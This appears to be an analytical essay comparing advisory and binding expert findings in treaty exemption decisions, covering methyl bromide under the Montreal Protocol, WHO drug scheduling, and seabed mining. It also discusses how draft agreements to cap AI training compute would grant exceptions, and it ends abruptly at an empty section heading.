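# Binding and advisory expert findings in decisions on international exemptions, and the case of AI training

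## What experts find, what governments decide, and what "binding" can mean

Many international agreements allow *exemptions*, which are permissions to do, within stated limits, something the agreement otherwise bans. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, phases out many chemicals but can allow farmers to keep using one of them, methyl bromide, where no alternative would work. Two groups usually handle a request for an exemption. A panel of experts examines the facts, such as whether a substitute exists. Then a *political body*, which consists of government representatives and decides for all the parties to the agreement, grants or refuses the request.

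Treaties differ in how much weight they give the panel's answer. Some let governments ignore it, some let them reject it only by a large majority, and some give them no vote at all. The usual labels, "advisory" and "binding", are too coarse to describe these arrangements, because a rule may bind governments to the experts' facts but not to their advice, bind only when the experts say no, or bind an international meeting without binding any country's courts. These distinctions now matter for AI training too. Nobody has yet agreed an international limit on training advanced AI systems, but existing drafts of one provide for exceptions that somebody would have to grant.

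### The path of one request

In May 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited American users of methyl bromide to apply for exemptions. Growers inject the gas into soil to kill pests before planting, but it destroys ozone. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses the parties accepted as "critical". *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a judgment of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes how EPA's biologists and economists reviewed the applications and chose which ones to put forward. The international request therefore came from the government, not the growers. In February 2003 the United States nominated sixteen uses, for a total of about 10,000 metric tons.

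Two panels, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (MBTOC) and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), then evaluated every country's nomination. They used criteria from the UN Environment Programme's *Decision IX/6*, which the parties adopted in 1997. The panels assessed whether the user had a technically and economically feasible alternative, whether the country had done what it feasibly could to minimise use and emissions, whether existing stocks could meet the need, and whether anyone was making a proper effort to develop substitutes and get them approved. The nominating government itself judged one further condition, which was outside the panels' brief: that going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption".

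The panels sent their recommendation to the parties' meeting in November 2003. The governments deadlocked and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004, where they agreed on 8,942 tons for the United States. New production and imports could supply 7,659 tons of this, and the rest had to come from stocks.

Even then, the decision alone did not allow any grower to fumigate a field. EPA first had to write a national rule, which it issued in December 2004. In a later round, UNEP's *Decision XVII/9* committed the parties only to "endeavour to license, permit, authorize or allocate" the agreed quantities, and the American statute provides that EPA "may" exempt critical uses. A request can therefore fail at the national level before any international expert sees it, or after the world's governments have approved it.

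The steps can come in a different order. Under UNEP's *Decision IX/7*, a country facing an emergency may use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide once it has notified the treaty's secretariat. The experts evaluate the use afterwards, when the gas is already in the ground, so their conclusions can affect only the guidance for future emergencies.

### Findings, recommendations and decisions

A *technical finding* is an expert body's answer to a question of fact or prediction, such as whether any substitute works on a particular crop and soil, or how much damage a ton of the gas will do. A *recommendation* is the expert body's advice on what to decide, based on its findings and a judgement about what they justify. Whoever has the power to grant or refuse the exemption makes the decision. An *override* is a political body's decision to grant or refuse an exemption against the experts' recommendation.

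Governments can override an expert recommendation without disputing the experts' facts. The clearest example is the *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), under which governments decide which drugs to place under international control. The World Health Organization (WHO) examines a substance and sends an assessment and recommendations to the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of governments. The assessment covers how likely people are to abuse the drug, how serious the resulting problem is, and how useful the drug is in medicine. The recommendations cover what controls, if any, would be appropriate. Article 2 makes the assessments, but not the recommendations, "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". The Commission must also bear in mind economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors before it decides.

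Suppose WHO reports that a sedative causes dependence and recommends strict control. The Commission may not dispute that the sedative causes dependence, but it may leave the drug uncontrolled on the ground that licensing rules would, in practice, keep it out of rural hospitals. The governments would then have accepted the finding but refused the recommendation, which the treaty allows.

Article 3 lets a country exempt a medicine that contains a controlled substance from many of the usual controls, if the country itself finds that the medicine carries little or no risk of abuse and that nobody could readily extract the drug from it. No international expert has to agree beforehand. If WHO or another country later has doubts, the same formula applies to ending the exemption. WHO assesses the medicine, its assessment settles the medical and scientific points, and the Commission "may decide to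 terminate" the exemption.

In practice, findings and recommendations are harder to separate than these texts suggest. Whether an alternative to methyl bromide is "economically feasible" depends on how much extra cost a grower ought to bear, which no field trial can settle. WHO has to find both that people abuse a drug and that the abuse amounts to a problem "warranting" international control, and judging what warrants control is already a good part of the eventual decision. The 1971 convention does not specify what counts as a medical or scientific matter, and its article of definitions has no entry for the phrase. When findings bind and recommendations do not, experts have a reason to present judgements as facts, and governments have a reason to present disputed facts as matters of policy.

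### Degrees of force

An expert finding is *advisory* if the political body must receive it but need not follow it. For methyl bromide, for example, the parties asked TEAP to "make recommendations", and the Protocol exempts only what "the Parties decide to permit". A somewhat stronger version adds a *duty to give reasons*. Governments can still depart from the advice, but they must publicly explain why, so that critics, and sometimes a court, can test their reasons.

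Under *required clearance*, nobody can grant an exemption without a favourable expert finding, but the political body may still refuse the exemption. When a finding is *decisive on scientific questions only*, the political body must accept the experts' facts but remains free to decide everything else, as with WHO and the Commission.

A finding is *standing unless rejected* if it takes effect by itself and the political body can stop it only by a specified vote. The model comes from deep-sea mining. The convention on the law of the sea put the international seabed under an authority with a 36-member Council of governments, and a company or state that wants to explore there needs an approved plan of work. Approval is a licence rather than an exemption from a ban, but the same procedure would work for either. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994),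 the Council must approve any plan that its expert commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved.

That bar is very high because three of the chambers have only four members each. If 34 of the 36 members vote to reject a plan, the other two can still save it by voting against rejection if both sit in the same four-member chamber, because a two–two split is not a majority.

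Last, a finding is *final* if it settles the matter without a political vote, so that the experts make the decision, subject at most to appeal.

The table sets out what each degree leaves open. "Favourable" means favourable to the exemption.

| Degree of force | Favourable finding: who can still grant? | Favourable finding: who can still refuse? | Unfavourable finding: who can still grant? | Unfavourable finding: who can still refuse? |
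|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Political body | Political body | Political body | Political body |
| Advisory, with a duty to give reasons | Political body | Political body, if it gives reasons | Political body, if it gives reasons | Political body |
| Required clearance | Political body | Political body | Nobody | Refusal is automatic |
| Decisive on scientific questions only | Political body | Political body, on non-scientific grounds | Political body, on non-scientific grounds | Political body |
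| Standing unless rejected | Grant is automatic unless the political body rejects it | Political body, by the set vote | Political body, by the set vote (in the seabed rule, by its usual vote on matters of substance) | Refusal is automatic unless the political body rejects it (in the seabed rule, the political body simply does not approve) |
| Final | Expert body | Nobody, except on appeal | Nobody, except on appeal | Expert body |

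The rule in the row for findings that decide only scientific questions is weaker than it sounds. The political body can grant or refuse in exactly the same cases as under an advisory rule, but it can't justify its decision by disputing the science. Even that limit is hard to enforce if the body doesn't give its reasons. Article 2 of the 1971 convention doesn't require the Commission to explain its decisions, so an observer may be unable to tell whether the governments weighed other factors against WHO's science or just disbelieved it.

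### Rules that bind in one direction

Required clearance and the seabed rule are both called "binding", but they have nearly opposite effects. Under required clearance, a negative finding from the experts ends the matter, while a positive finding only allows a political decision to follow. Under the seabed rule, a positive finding is very hard to stop. A negative finding has much less force because the Council can still approve the plan under its usual rules, which require consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority that no chamber opposes.

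Each rule guards against a different mistake. Required clearance suits a field where the worst outcome is governments granting a harmful exemption as a favour or in exchange for something else. The seabed rule protects an applicant who meets the technical conditions from governments that would rather the activity not happen. The choice between these rules matters more than the word "binding", and a drafter who writes only that expert findings "shall be binding" has not made it.

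The direction in which a finding binds also determines what happens when the experts cannot tell. Under the seabed rules, the Council is as free to decide when the commission makes no recommendation as when it recommends against the plan. Under required clearance, "we do not know" has the same effect as a no, because the favourable finding is missing. A purely advisory rule lets governments interpret the uncertainty as they like. This matters little where experts can nearly always answer the question, but it may decide most cases where they often cannot.

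### On whom a finding binds

A finding that binds a political body does not necessarily bind individual states. When the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adds a drug to one of the lists in the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, the decision takes full effect for each country after 180 days, unless the country gives notice within that time that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. A country that gives notice must state its reasons and still apply minimum controls, including licences for manufacture and trade. Any country may also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the Council may confirm, alter or reverse it. The Convention's paragraph on review does not repeat the clause that makes WHO's scientific assessments determinative, so they arguably bind the Commission but not the Council. When the Commission ends an exemption,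 however, Article 3 allows no partial opt-out, and all parties must end it within 180 days.

The parties' decisions may not be enforceable in national courts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued EPA over its 2004 rule, arguing that the agency had allowed more new methyl bromide than the decisions permitted. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim without deciding whether EPA had complied. It held that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that no federal court could enforce them. The court reasoned that the Protocol's clause on critical uses was an "agreement to agree", and that the decisions made under it were political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation. The judges thought that treating the decisions as law would raise a serious constitutional problem, because Congress would have given lawmaking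 power to an annual meeting of foreign governments.

The holding is narrow. It covered decisions that governments took after ratification, under a treaty whose wording did not suggest that those decisions would bind domestic courts. The judges left room for Congress to legislate otherwise, and a concurring judge stressed that the case did not settle what force American courts must give to the judgments of an international tribunal. Still, the case shows how little an international rule on expert findings can achieve alone. If the parties' unanimous decision had no force in an American court, the panel's finding behind it could hardly have any. Drafters who want a finding to stop a company, rather than just embarrass a government, need national legislation that gives it that effect.

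### Exceptions to a limit on AI training

These choices already appear in draft agreements on AI. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the United States. It would set a *compute cap*, banning any training run (the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters) that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. A technical body could authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but any member of a council whose first members would be the United States and China could veto them. In a closely related draft, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, named after a 2025 book on the subject, *Article IV* requires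 a two-thirds vote of the council for an exception. It also calls for the agency's head to judge that the activity is safe. This is close to required clearance, but the wording leaves unclear whether every exception needs that judgement or only those outside the listed fields.

Under both drafts, experts would face a harder question than the one about methyl bromide. A panel can test a substitute fumigant in a field before it reports. For a request to train a model above the cap, experts would have to judge what a system that does not yet exist will be able to do, which Scher and colleagues say nobody can predict with confidence before it is trained.

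## The Montreal Protocol: advisory findings on methyl bromide

Since 2004, governments have decided on methyl bromide exemptions using expert advice they are free to reject. Requests, recommendations and decisions are all in tonnes, so how far governments departed from the advice is easier to measure than under most treaties. Governments had serious disputes about the advice between 2003 and 2006, mostly over American requests. After that the requests shrank, and by 2024 only one was left, for a strawberry nursery in Canada.

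### How a request becomes a tonnage

Article 2H of the Protocol bans the production and consumption of methyl bromide. The ban took effect in 2005 for developed countries and in 2015 for developing ones. "Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports, so using up old stocks does not count. Developed countries first had to make cuts from 1991 levels of 25% by 1999, 50% by 2001 and 70% by 2003, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion and Regulation of Methyl Bromide*, a briefing for the US Congress (Morrissey 2004). In practice the parties grant exemptions by consensus, so a country cannot get one without the consent of the others.

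The parties set the calendar for requests in November 2004, in UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. A government sends its nomination to the treaty's secretariat by 24 January. Small groups of MBTOC members read it in February and list what is missing, and the government has until late March to answer. The full committee meets in April. TEAP, its parent panel, reviews the results in May, and the secretariat publishes them. A government that objects to its result can meet the committee in July and send more evidence in August. MBTOC then reassesses only the contested and incomplete nominations, and the final report comes out in October, before the parties' annual meeting.

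MBTOC recommends a request in full if it meets the criteria of Decision IX/6 and does not recommend it if it fails them. It can also recommend a smaller amount, or say it is "unable to assess" the request and ask for more information. According to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the committee has recommended less than a government wanted when it thought a workable alternative was available, or when the government had not shown otherwise for part of the request. It has also accepted some use of methyl bromide by growers who had an alternative but needed time to switch.

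MBTOC cannot run a trial on every farm, so it relies on *standard presumptions*, which are general assumptions such as how much gas a grower needs per hectare. A lower assumed dose reduces every request that depends on it, so these assumptions can matter more than any single judgement about a crop. The committee must state and justify them in its reports, and the parties must approve them every year. To change one, the committee needs approval at the parties' meeting before the year in which it will use the new figure. It must set a presumption aside where a government shows that its circumstances are different.

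The government requesting an exemption bears the burden of proof. But the parties softened this rule in the preamble to UNEP's *Decision XVI/2*, also from November 2004. They wrote that where a recommendation lacks technical and economic justification, "particular consideration should be given to the Party's nomination", so a poorly justified recommended cut counts in the applicant's favour.

Applicants also have some control over the facts, because growers cannot legally use an alternative pesticide that their country's regulators have not registered. Under the 2004 procedures, MBTOC is to recommend the exemption unless something else would work. UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004) records that the experts had to recommend "a substantial number" of requests in the first round because national or local rules blocked alternatives that were otherwise available.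 Such findings are correct, but they partly reflect the applicant's own legislation.

Some expert findings in that first round also had little independent support. In October 2003 TEAP placed 47 nominations, covering 10,514 tonnes or about two-thirds of the round's total, in a category called "noted". For these, MBTOC had been unable to determine why an alternative would fail, but had accepted the governments' statements that it would. The parties told the experts to reclassify the requests as "recommended", "not recommended" or "unable to assess", and the experts then recommended 44 of the 47 in whole or in part, for 8,511 tonnes. Neither the experts nor the parties had settled how much extra cost makes an alternative economically unfeasible. The March 2004 meeting listed seven kinds of data that might help, such as the loss per hectare and the change in profit margin, but set no threshold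 for any of them.

### Two extraordinary meetings

The requests for 2005 alarmed many governments. The United States alone asked for 39% of its 1991 level. Some delegates thought exemptions on this scale would take the Protocol in a very different direction from the one the parties had planned, while others answered that too little flexibility could prevent any agreement. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, and in March 2004 they met in Montreal for the treaty's first extraordinary meeting.

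The parties agreed on two limits for each country. One covered its total critical use, and the other covered how much of that use could come from new production or imports, which could not exceed 30% of the country's 1991 level. The American limit on new supply was 7,659 tonnes, which implies a 1991 level of roughly 25,500 tonnes.

The 30% ceiling was the same share developed countries had been allowed since the 70% cut of 2003, so in its first year the ban did not lower the limit on new American supply. An environmental group told the meeting that recent data suggested American stockpiles of more than 40% of the 1991 level. If that was right, the United States already held more gas than the 8,942 tonnes the meeting let it use.

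The governments nevertheless stayed close to their experts' figures. Countries first requested 15,838 tonnes for 2005, of which TEAP and MBTOC recommended 13,158. The amounts listed in the Montreal decision add up to about 13,436 tonnes, 2% more than recommended. Part of the difference came from a correction to Italy's figures that the experts had announced, and from an additional quantity for strawberries that the meeting gave Spain after Spain supplied information TEAP had invited it to send.

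The parties also sided with the experts on how long exemptions should last. The United States proposed to fix its amounts for three years, at 9,446 tonnes for 2005, 8,943 for 2006 and 8,425 for 2007. TEAP warned that exemptions of more than one year might discourage growers from adopting alternatives. The Montreal meeting granted exemptions for one year only and postponed the question of longer ones. Under yearly review, the parties later approved 6,749 tonnes for the United States for 2007, a fifth less than it had sought in 2004.

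The parties followed the same pattern for 2006. At the regular meeting in Prague in November 2004, they agreed on most of the requests but not on all the amounts. They provisionally approved the disputed portions, sent them back to MBTOC and called a second extraordinary meeting for July 2005. The American portion came to 2,195 tonnes, mainly for peppers, tomatoes, strawberries and the replanting of orchards. After the committee's review, the parties granted 988 tonnes for those uses, less than half. They granted another 189 tonnes for ornamental plants and dry-cured ham, which had not been on the provisional list. In UNEP's *Decision Ex.II/1*, the parties described the quantities as those recommended by TEAP.

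This procedure was a useful alternative to an override. When a government thought the experts had made a mistake, they considered its case again, and it did not get everything it wanted. But the procedure took eight months and an additional international meeting, and the parties specified that it was exceptional and applied only in 2005. The limit on new supply also did not change. The United States received 7,658 tonnes of new production and imports for 2006, again 30% of its 1991 level.

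### Pressure on the experts

Much of the argument was about the committee itself. During the Montreal meeting a representative of California's strawberry growers said that the experts' figure for his members was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Jonathan Banks, an MBTOC co-chair, replied from the floor that the argument was strong and agreed with the request. The European Community's delegate objected that other countries' growers had nobody in the room to argue for them and that the panel ought to follow its procedure. Banks then withdrew his agreement, explaining that he had repeated the growers' number without meaning to endorse it and that the rules did not let the committee change a recommendation during a meeting. The parties agreed to a United States request that MBTOC take up the matter at its next session, which began two days after the meeting closed. In November the parties added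 219 tonnes for American strawberries to the 1,834 tonnes they had already approved.

Although nobody acted improperly in asking, the episode shows how exposed the experts were to pressure from governments. That pressure extended beyond a single number to the standards the experts applied. In February 2004, TEAP had indicated that it intended to change the standard MBTOC used to review requests. At the close of the Montreal meeting, the United States, speaking also for Australia, Canada and six other countries, said that only the parties could change the standards and that the experts should apply none that the parties had not endorsed. Another delegate opposed a proposal from the Dominican Republic that would have let TEAP decide on renewals of exemptions, arguing that this power belonged to the parties. The proposal was the closest the parties came in these years to giving the experts'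 view binding force, but the Dominican Republic later withdrew it for other reasons.

The reform of MBTOC that followed in November 2004 had some clear merits. The committee now had to cite its evidence when it proposed a cut and point to places with similar conditions where the alternative worked. If it treated two countries differently over the same crop, it had to explain why. It also had to publish a yearly work plan. The parties wanted about half of the members to come from developing countries, up from about 30%, and asked for more people with first-hand experience of replacing methyl bromide, as well as agricultural economists and specialists in pesticide registration.

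The same reform gave governments more control over the experts' methods. Besides voting each year on the presumptions, the parties were to approve the committee's table of the conditions under which each alternative is feasible, and every later change to it. They told MBTOC to judge case by case how fast growers could switch, instead of using one rate for everybody. The parties could have ignored the committee's recommendations, which had no legal force, but they still set rules for how it reached them. An unfavourable recommendation evidently put them at some disadvantage in negotiation.

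Rules on the experts' private interests took longer. The 2004 text said only that members should declare their interests, in a form still to be agreed, and the parties adopted the details in New Delhi in 2006. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2006) describes the debate at that meeting. Greenpeace wanted experts with no financial connection to the chemical industry, while some delegates feared that a long list of relevant interests would shut many existing TEAP members out of certain assessments. Under the final rules, members must disclose each year any business, government or financial interest in ozone-depleting substances or their alternatives, and any company funding for their work on the panel. Someone with a conflict may have to sit out all or part of a decision, and TEAP must report annually on the interests declared and on how it resolved any conflicts.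 Yet an interest counts as a conflict only if it would influence the expert's work, which leaves a good deal to the judgement of the members and co-chairs. Much stricter rules would probably have been impractical, because the parties had just asked for people with practical experience of fumigation and its substitutes, and many such people work for, or advise, somebody with a stake in the panel's findings.

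### New Delhi, 2006

At the New Delhi meeting, from 30 October to 3 November 2006, the parties had to decide on exemptions for 2008 and some additional amounts for 2007. A few developed countries argued that MBTOC was only advisory, so the parties could question its recommendations. Others replied that the parties were in no position to question a technical body. The first group was right about the law, but the second wanted to establish a practice of accepting the recommendations. Switzerland called accepting the recommended quantities a matter of principle. The European Community accepted significant cuts to its own members' requests and argued that following the experts would send an important signal to developing countries.

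Australia, Israel, New Zealand and the United States challenged particular recommendations. The American objections were the broadest. According to the Bulletin, the US delegate said that MBTOC had exceeded its mandate by substituting its own judgement for that of the nominating governments, and had not followed the agreed procedures. He said it had assumed a uniform 25% rate of transition to alternatives without considering the circumstances of each nomination. He also questioned how much gas the committee assumed growers would use, and how it had decided that alternatives were economically feasible.

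Some of this criticism was fair under the parties' own rules. In the 2004 procedures, the parties preferred case-by-case estimates of transition times and warned against using a single rate, which is what a flat 25% looks like. The complaint about "substituting its judgement" is weaker, because the parties had asked the committee to assess whether a government's claim is true.

All four countries received more than MBTOC had recommended for some of their uses. According to campaign groups, the American total for 2008 was 5,356 tonnes, which was 1,017 tonnes (23%) more than the 4,339 tonnes recommended. Other evidence supports the total. EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* gives the amount authorised for 2008 as 21% of the 1991 level, which works out at about 5,360 tonnes. Beyond Pesticides' *Montreal Protocol Nations Grant U.S. Methyl Bromide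 Uses Despite Ban* (2006), a news item from an American campaign group, reported a grant of 5,900 tons, which is almost the same amount if the group meant American short tons. The recommended figure is less well supported, because Beyond Pesticides wrote that the experts had advised a larger reduction but gave no tonnage.

The excess reflects more than political interference. The Bulletin lists several justifications for the higher amounts, including technical errors, new information and negotiated compromise, but does not divide the tonnage among them. The whole excess is an override in the sense that the parties granted more than the experts advised, but where MBTOC had made a mistake or lacked a relevant fact, the parties were correcting its finding. Only the compromise was a decision to depart from it. The parties were still somewhat cautious about departing from the experts' view, and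 a note in UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2007) shows that they made at least one of the New Delhi amounts conditional on what TEAP would report the following year.

American growers did not get the full amount. The trade magazine PCT reported in *EPA authorizes critical uses of methyl bromide for 2008* that the agency authorised 4,813.5 tonnes, including just over 3,000 tonnes from new production or imports. If the campaign groups' figure for the recommendation is right, the EPA cut about half of the disputed excess.

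### Was 2006 typical?

The table shows the totals that TEAP published in 2024 beside EPA's figures for the United States. TEAP's totals for 2005 to 2007 are rounded where they exceed 10,000 tonnes. EPA drew up its list before the parties decided on exemptions for 2010.

| Year of use | Requested by all countries (tonnes) | Approved for all countries (tonnes) | Share approved | US request (% of 1991 level) | US approval (% of 1991 level) |
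|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 | 86% | 39 | 37 |
| 2006 | 15,610 | 13,410 | 86% | 35 | 32 |
| 2007 | 10,670 | 9,161 | 86% | 29 | 26 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% | 23 | 21 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 84% | 19.5 | 16.7 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 | 88% | 15.7 | – |

Judged by these totals, the New Delhi decisions on 2008 were ordinary. The parties approved between 84% and 88% of the requested amount in every one of these years, and the United States did better than the average. It received about nine-tenths of its request for 2008, as it had for 2006 and 2007. (An earlier EPA page, *2008 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, gives the original request for 2008 as 25% of the 1991 level. On that figure the parties approved 84% of it.)

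The totals don't show what the experts recommended, however. An approval of 84% can mean that the experts cut the request by 16% and the parties agreed, or that the experts cut it by a third and the parties restored half of the cut. Evidence on how the parties treated the recommendations suggests that New Delhi was unusual. The Montreal decision exceeded the recommended total for all countries by about 2%, and for the disputed American requests for 2006 the parties waited for a new expert review. In the decisions for 2005 and 2006 that came out of those meetings, the parties described the quantities they allocated as those TEAP had recommended. That phrase is missing from the corresponding paragraph of the decision on 2007, adopted in December 2005. This may be only a change in drafting, but it could also mean that the parties had begun to move away from the experts' figures a year before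 New Delhi.

The American share of all approved tonnage rose from about 60% for 2005 to about 77% for 2008, because other countries were giving up methyl bromide faster. The limit on the European Community's production and consumption for critical uses fell from roughly 4,290 tonnes for 2005 to 245 tonnes for 2008. At New Delhi, Switzerland asked why some countries were switching to alternatives so much faster than others. The Bulletin reported that delegates spoke of "methyl bromide guzzlers".

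### Damage, or the price of keeping a large user inside

Arguably, the exemptions weakened the whole agreement. Developing countries had accepted early limits on the understanding that rich countries would stop using methyl bromide, except in small quantities. Their delegates said in Montreal that farmers who had given up the gas could hardly compete with American farmers who still had it, and that large exemptions could undo phase-outs already under way. The parties were due to set further cuts for developing countries in 2003, under a 1997 decision, but several of those countries refused to agree to any until they knew how large the exemptions would be. The Montreal meeting postponed the question, "preferably" to no later than 2006. It also asked the Protocol's fund for developing countries to be flexible with those that had promised to finish early and were having difficulty.

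These harms were real, but overriding the experts contributed very little to them. UNEP reports that delegates complained about the quantities that countries had nominated and that TEAP had recommended. Had the Montreal meeting followed the experts exactly, it would still have approved more than 13,000 tonnes, and developing countries would have had almost the same grievance. The criteria let a grower keep using the gas wherever no alternative was affordable or legal, so even a binding recommendation would have produced large exemptions. The New Delhi excess is stronger evidence that overriding the experts did harm, because there they had advised a substantial cut and the largest user got part of it reversed.

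The opposite reading is that the parties kept American cooperation by granting generous exemptions for a few years, and were right to do so. The threat to that cooperation was real. Congress had already moved the American deadline once, from 2001 to 2005. Morrissey reports that some lawmakers threatened to withdraw from the treaty when other countries questioned the American requests. A House subcommittee held a hearing on a bill that would have allowed production for critical uses at levels EPA approved, and extended the 2005 allowances each year until 2015. The bill went no further, and leaving the treaty would have hurt American manufacturers, who would have lost the right to export methyl bromide to countries still in it. But if the American government had expected a flat refusal, it might have taken these proposals more seriously.

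The D.C. Circuit had ruled in the Natural Resources Defense Council's suit that federal courts could not enforce the exemption amounts the parties had agreed. The main check on American use was therefore that the United States had to justify a new request to MBTOC each year and face other governments in person.

That check seems to have worked, though slowly. Requests fell from 18,700 tonnes for 2005, in more than 140 nominations, to 484 tonnes for 2014. They rose to 917 tonnes for 2015, when the ban began to apply to developing countries and some of them sought exemptions, then fell to 111 tonnes for 2020 and 3.9 tonnes for 2024. The only request for 2025 came from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes to fumigate a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. It was 26% less than Canada had received for 2024, and MBTOC provisionally recommended it in full in May 2024.

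Flexibility may not have caused the decline, since better alternatives would have reduced demand under a stricter rule as well. TEAP also warns against reading every fall in exemptions as a switch to alternatives, because users may have been drawing on gas made before the ban. It estimates that about 1,000 tonnes of such stocks may remain unreported. The exemption figures also leave out quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which the Protocol does not ban. Still, the fear that large early exemptions would become permanent was wrong. If the agreement had lost its authority in 2006, requests would not have fallen by more than half in the two years after the allowances for 2008.

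It is much less clear that the parties had to override the experts in New Delhi to get this result. The large exemptions of 2004, which may well have kept the United States in the treaty, were close to what the experts had recommended. In 2005 a second review by MBTOC removed more than half of a disputed American request, and the United States stayed. EPA then authorised only about nine-tenths of the American allowance for 2008, which suggests that growers could have managed with less than American diplomats had asked for. The case for flexibility strongly supports generous criteria, time to adapt and a chance to correct the experts' mistakes, but it gives weaker support to the extra thousand tonnes.

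## WHO expert committees: drug control and smallpox research

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could approve any tonnage they agreed on, whatever their experts had recommended. The two main drug-control treaties give governments less discretion. The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, an independent group of specialists in drugs and medicines, reviews the evidence on a substance's pharmacology, toxicity, abuse and medical value. WHO then sends recommendations based on that review to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a political body of 53 member governments.

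Most of these recommendations concern lists of controlled drugs, called schedules, rather than exemptions. Moving a drug to a less strict schedule can have much the same effect as an exemption, because it permits things the treaty would otherwise restrict. Both treaties also provide exemptions for medicines that contain a controlled drug but carry little risk.

### What the Commission may do with a recommendation

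The older treaty is the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), which covers opium, coca, cannabis and many synthetic opioids. Under Article 3, if WHO finds that a new substance is open to the same kind of abuse as drugs already listed and has similar ill effects, or that it is convertible into a listed drug, the Commission "may, in accordance with the recommendation" of WHO, add it to a schedule. The same wording applies to moving a drug between schedules and taking it off them.

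"May" leaves the Commission free to do nothing. "In accordance with" means that if it acts, it must make the change WHO recommended. The Commission can accept or reject a recommendation, but it cannot amend one. If WHO proposes Schedule I for an opioid, governments cannot compromise on the somewhat lighter Schedule II. In New Delhi, by contrast, they compromised on methyl bromide by settling on a figure above the experts' own. This is the most natural reading of Article 3, although the article does not state the rule explicitly. It also fits the Commission's practice in 2020, when members voted yes or no on WHO's proposals as WHO had worded them.

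On the same reading, the Commission cannot change a listing if WHO recommends no change. It can act before WHO only provisionally, by requiring countries to apply Schedule I controls to a new substance while it waits for WHO's view. Apart from that, the 1961 rule is a form of required clearance, for tightening controls as well as loosening them.

The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* covers hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives, and its negotiators changed WHO's role. An article on the negotiations, *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, describes the change as essentially a new form of communication, in which WHO sends an assessment of the substance together with any recommendations on control. As the first section explained, only the assessment binds the Commission, and only on medical and scientific matters. The negotiators also dropped the phrase "in accordance with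 the recommendation", so the Commission can choose a different schedule from the one WHO recommends.

The table compares the two procedures. The voting rule for the 1961 treaty comes from the CND Blog's notes of the Commission's proceedings, and the rest comes from the treaties.

| | 1961 Convention | 1971 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Can the Commission refuse a change WHO recommends? | Yes | Yes |
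| Can it make a different change instead? | No | Yes |
| Can it add a drug when WHO advises against control? | No, apart from provisional measures | Disputed |
| Votes needed | Simple majority | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| When a new listing takes effect | When a country receives notice of it | 180 days after notice |
| Time for a country to request a review | 90 days | 180 days |

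The voting rules can matter more than the difference in WHO's formal authority. Under the 1971 treaty, 18 members can block any change by voting against it, abstaining or staying away, even if WHO's science is beyond dispute and every other government agrees with its advice. A treaty can therefore give expert findings a strong legal status and still make the experts' advice hard to carry out. Under the seabed rule described earlier, by contrast, governments need a very large majority to block what the experts recommend.

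The schedule numbering often confuses readers because the two treaties use it differently. In the 1971 treaty, Schedule I is the strictest and Schedule IV the lightest. In the 1961 treaty, Schedule IV lists especially dangerous drugs that are also in Schedule I. Countries are to consider extra restrictions on these drugs, up to a ban on everything except research.

### Exempting a medicine

Suppose a company sells a headache tablet that contains a small dose of a barbiturate, a type of sedative listed under the 1971 treaty, mixed with other ingredients in a way that makes abuse unlikely. Under Article 3, the country where it is sold can exempt the tablet on its own finding, but it cannot exempt any medicine that contains a Schedule I substance. Even with an exemption, the manufacturer still needs a licence and remains open to inspection, the rules on records, reports and international trade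 still apply, and the country must keep the criminal penalties that enforce these duties. The country can waive mainly the controls that affect patients, such as the need for a prescription.

The country then notifies the UN Secretary-General, who informs WHO and the other parties. If WHO or another government later challenges the exemption, the Commission may end it for some or all of the waived controls after WHO's assessment. This also takes 36 votes, so 18 governments can keep an exemption in place against WHO's advice.

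The 1961 treaty reverses the order, so WHO's finding comes first. Medicines in Schedule III are exempt from most of the special rules on international trade. Before the Commission may add a preparation to that schedule, WHO must find that it is not liable to abuse, that it cannot produce ill effects, and that nobody could readily recover the drug in it. If the Commission adds the preparation, the lighter rules apply in every country that is a party.

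Delays affect different people depending on whether WHO's review comes before or after the exemption. Under the 1961 treaty, patients may wait for easier access to a harmless medicine until WHO has assessed it and a majority of the Commission has agreed to exempt it. Under the 1971 treaty, a medicine that turns out to be harmful can stay exempt until WHO has assessed it and 36 governments have voted to end the exemption, and countries then have another 180 days to comply. That seems reasonable for a headache tablet, because the harm from a mistaken exemption builds up slowly and governments can still stop it.

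### Appeals to another political body

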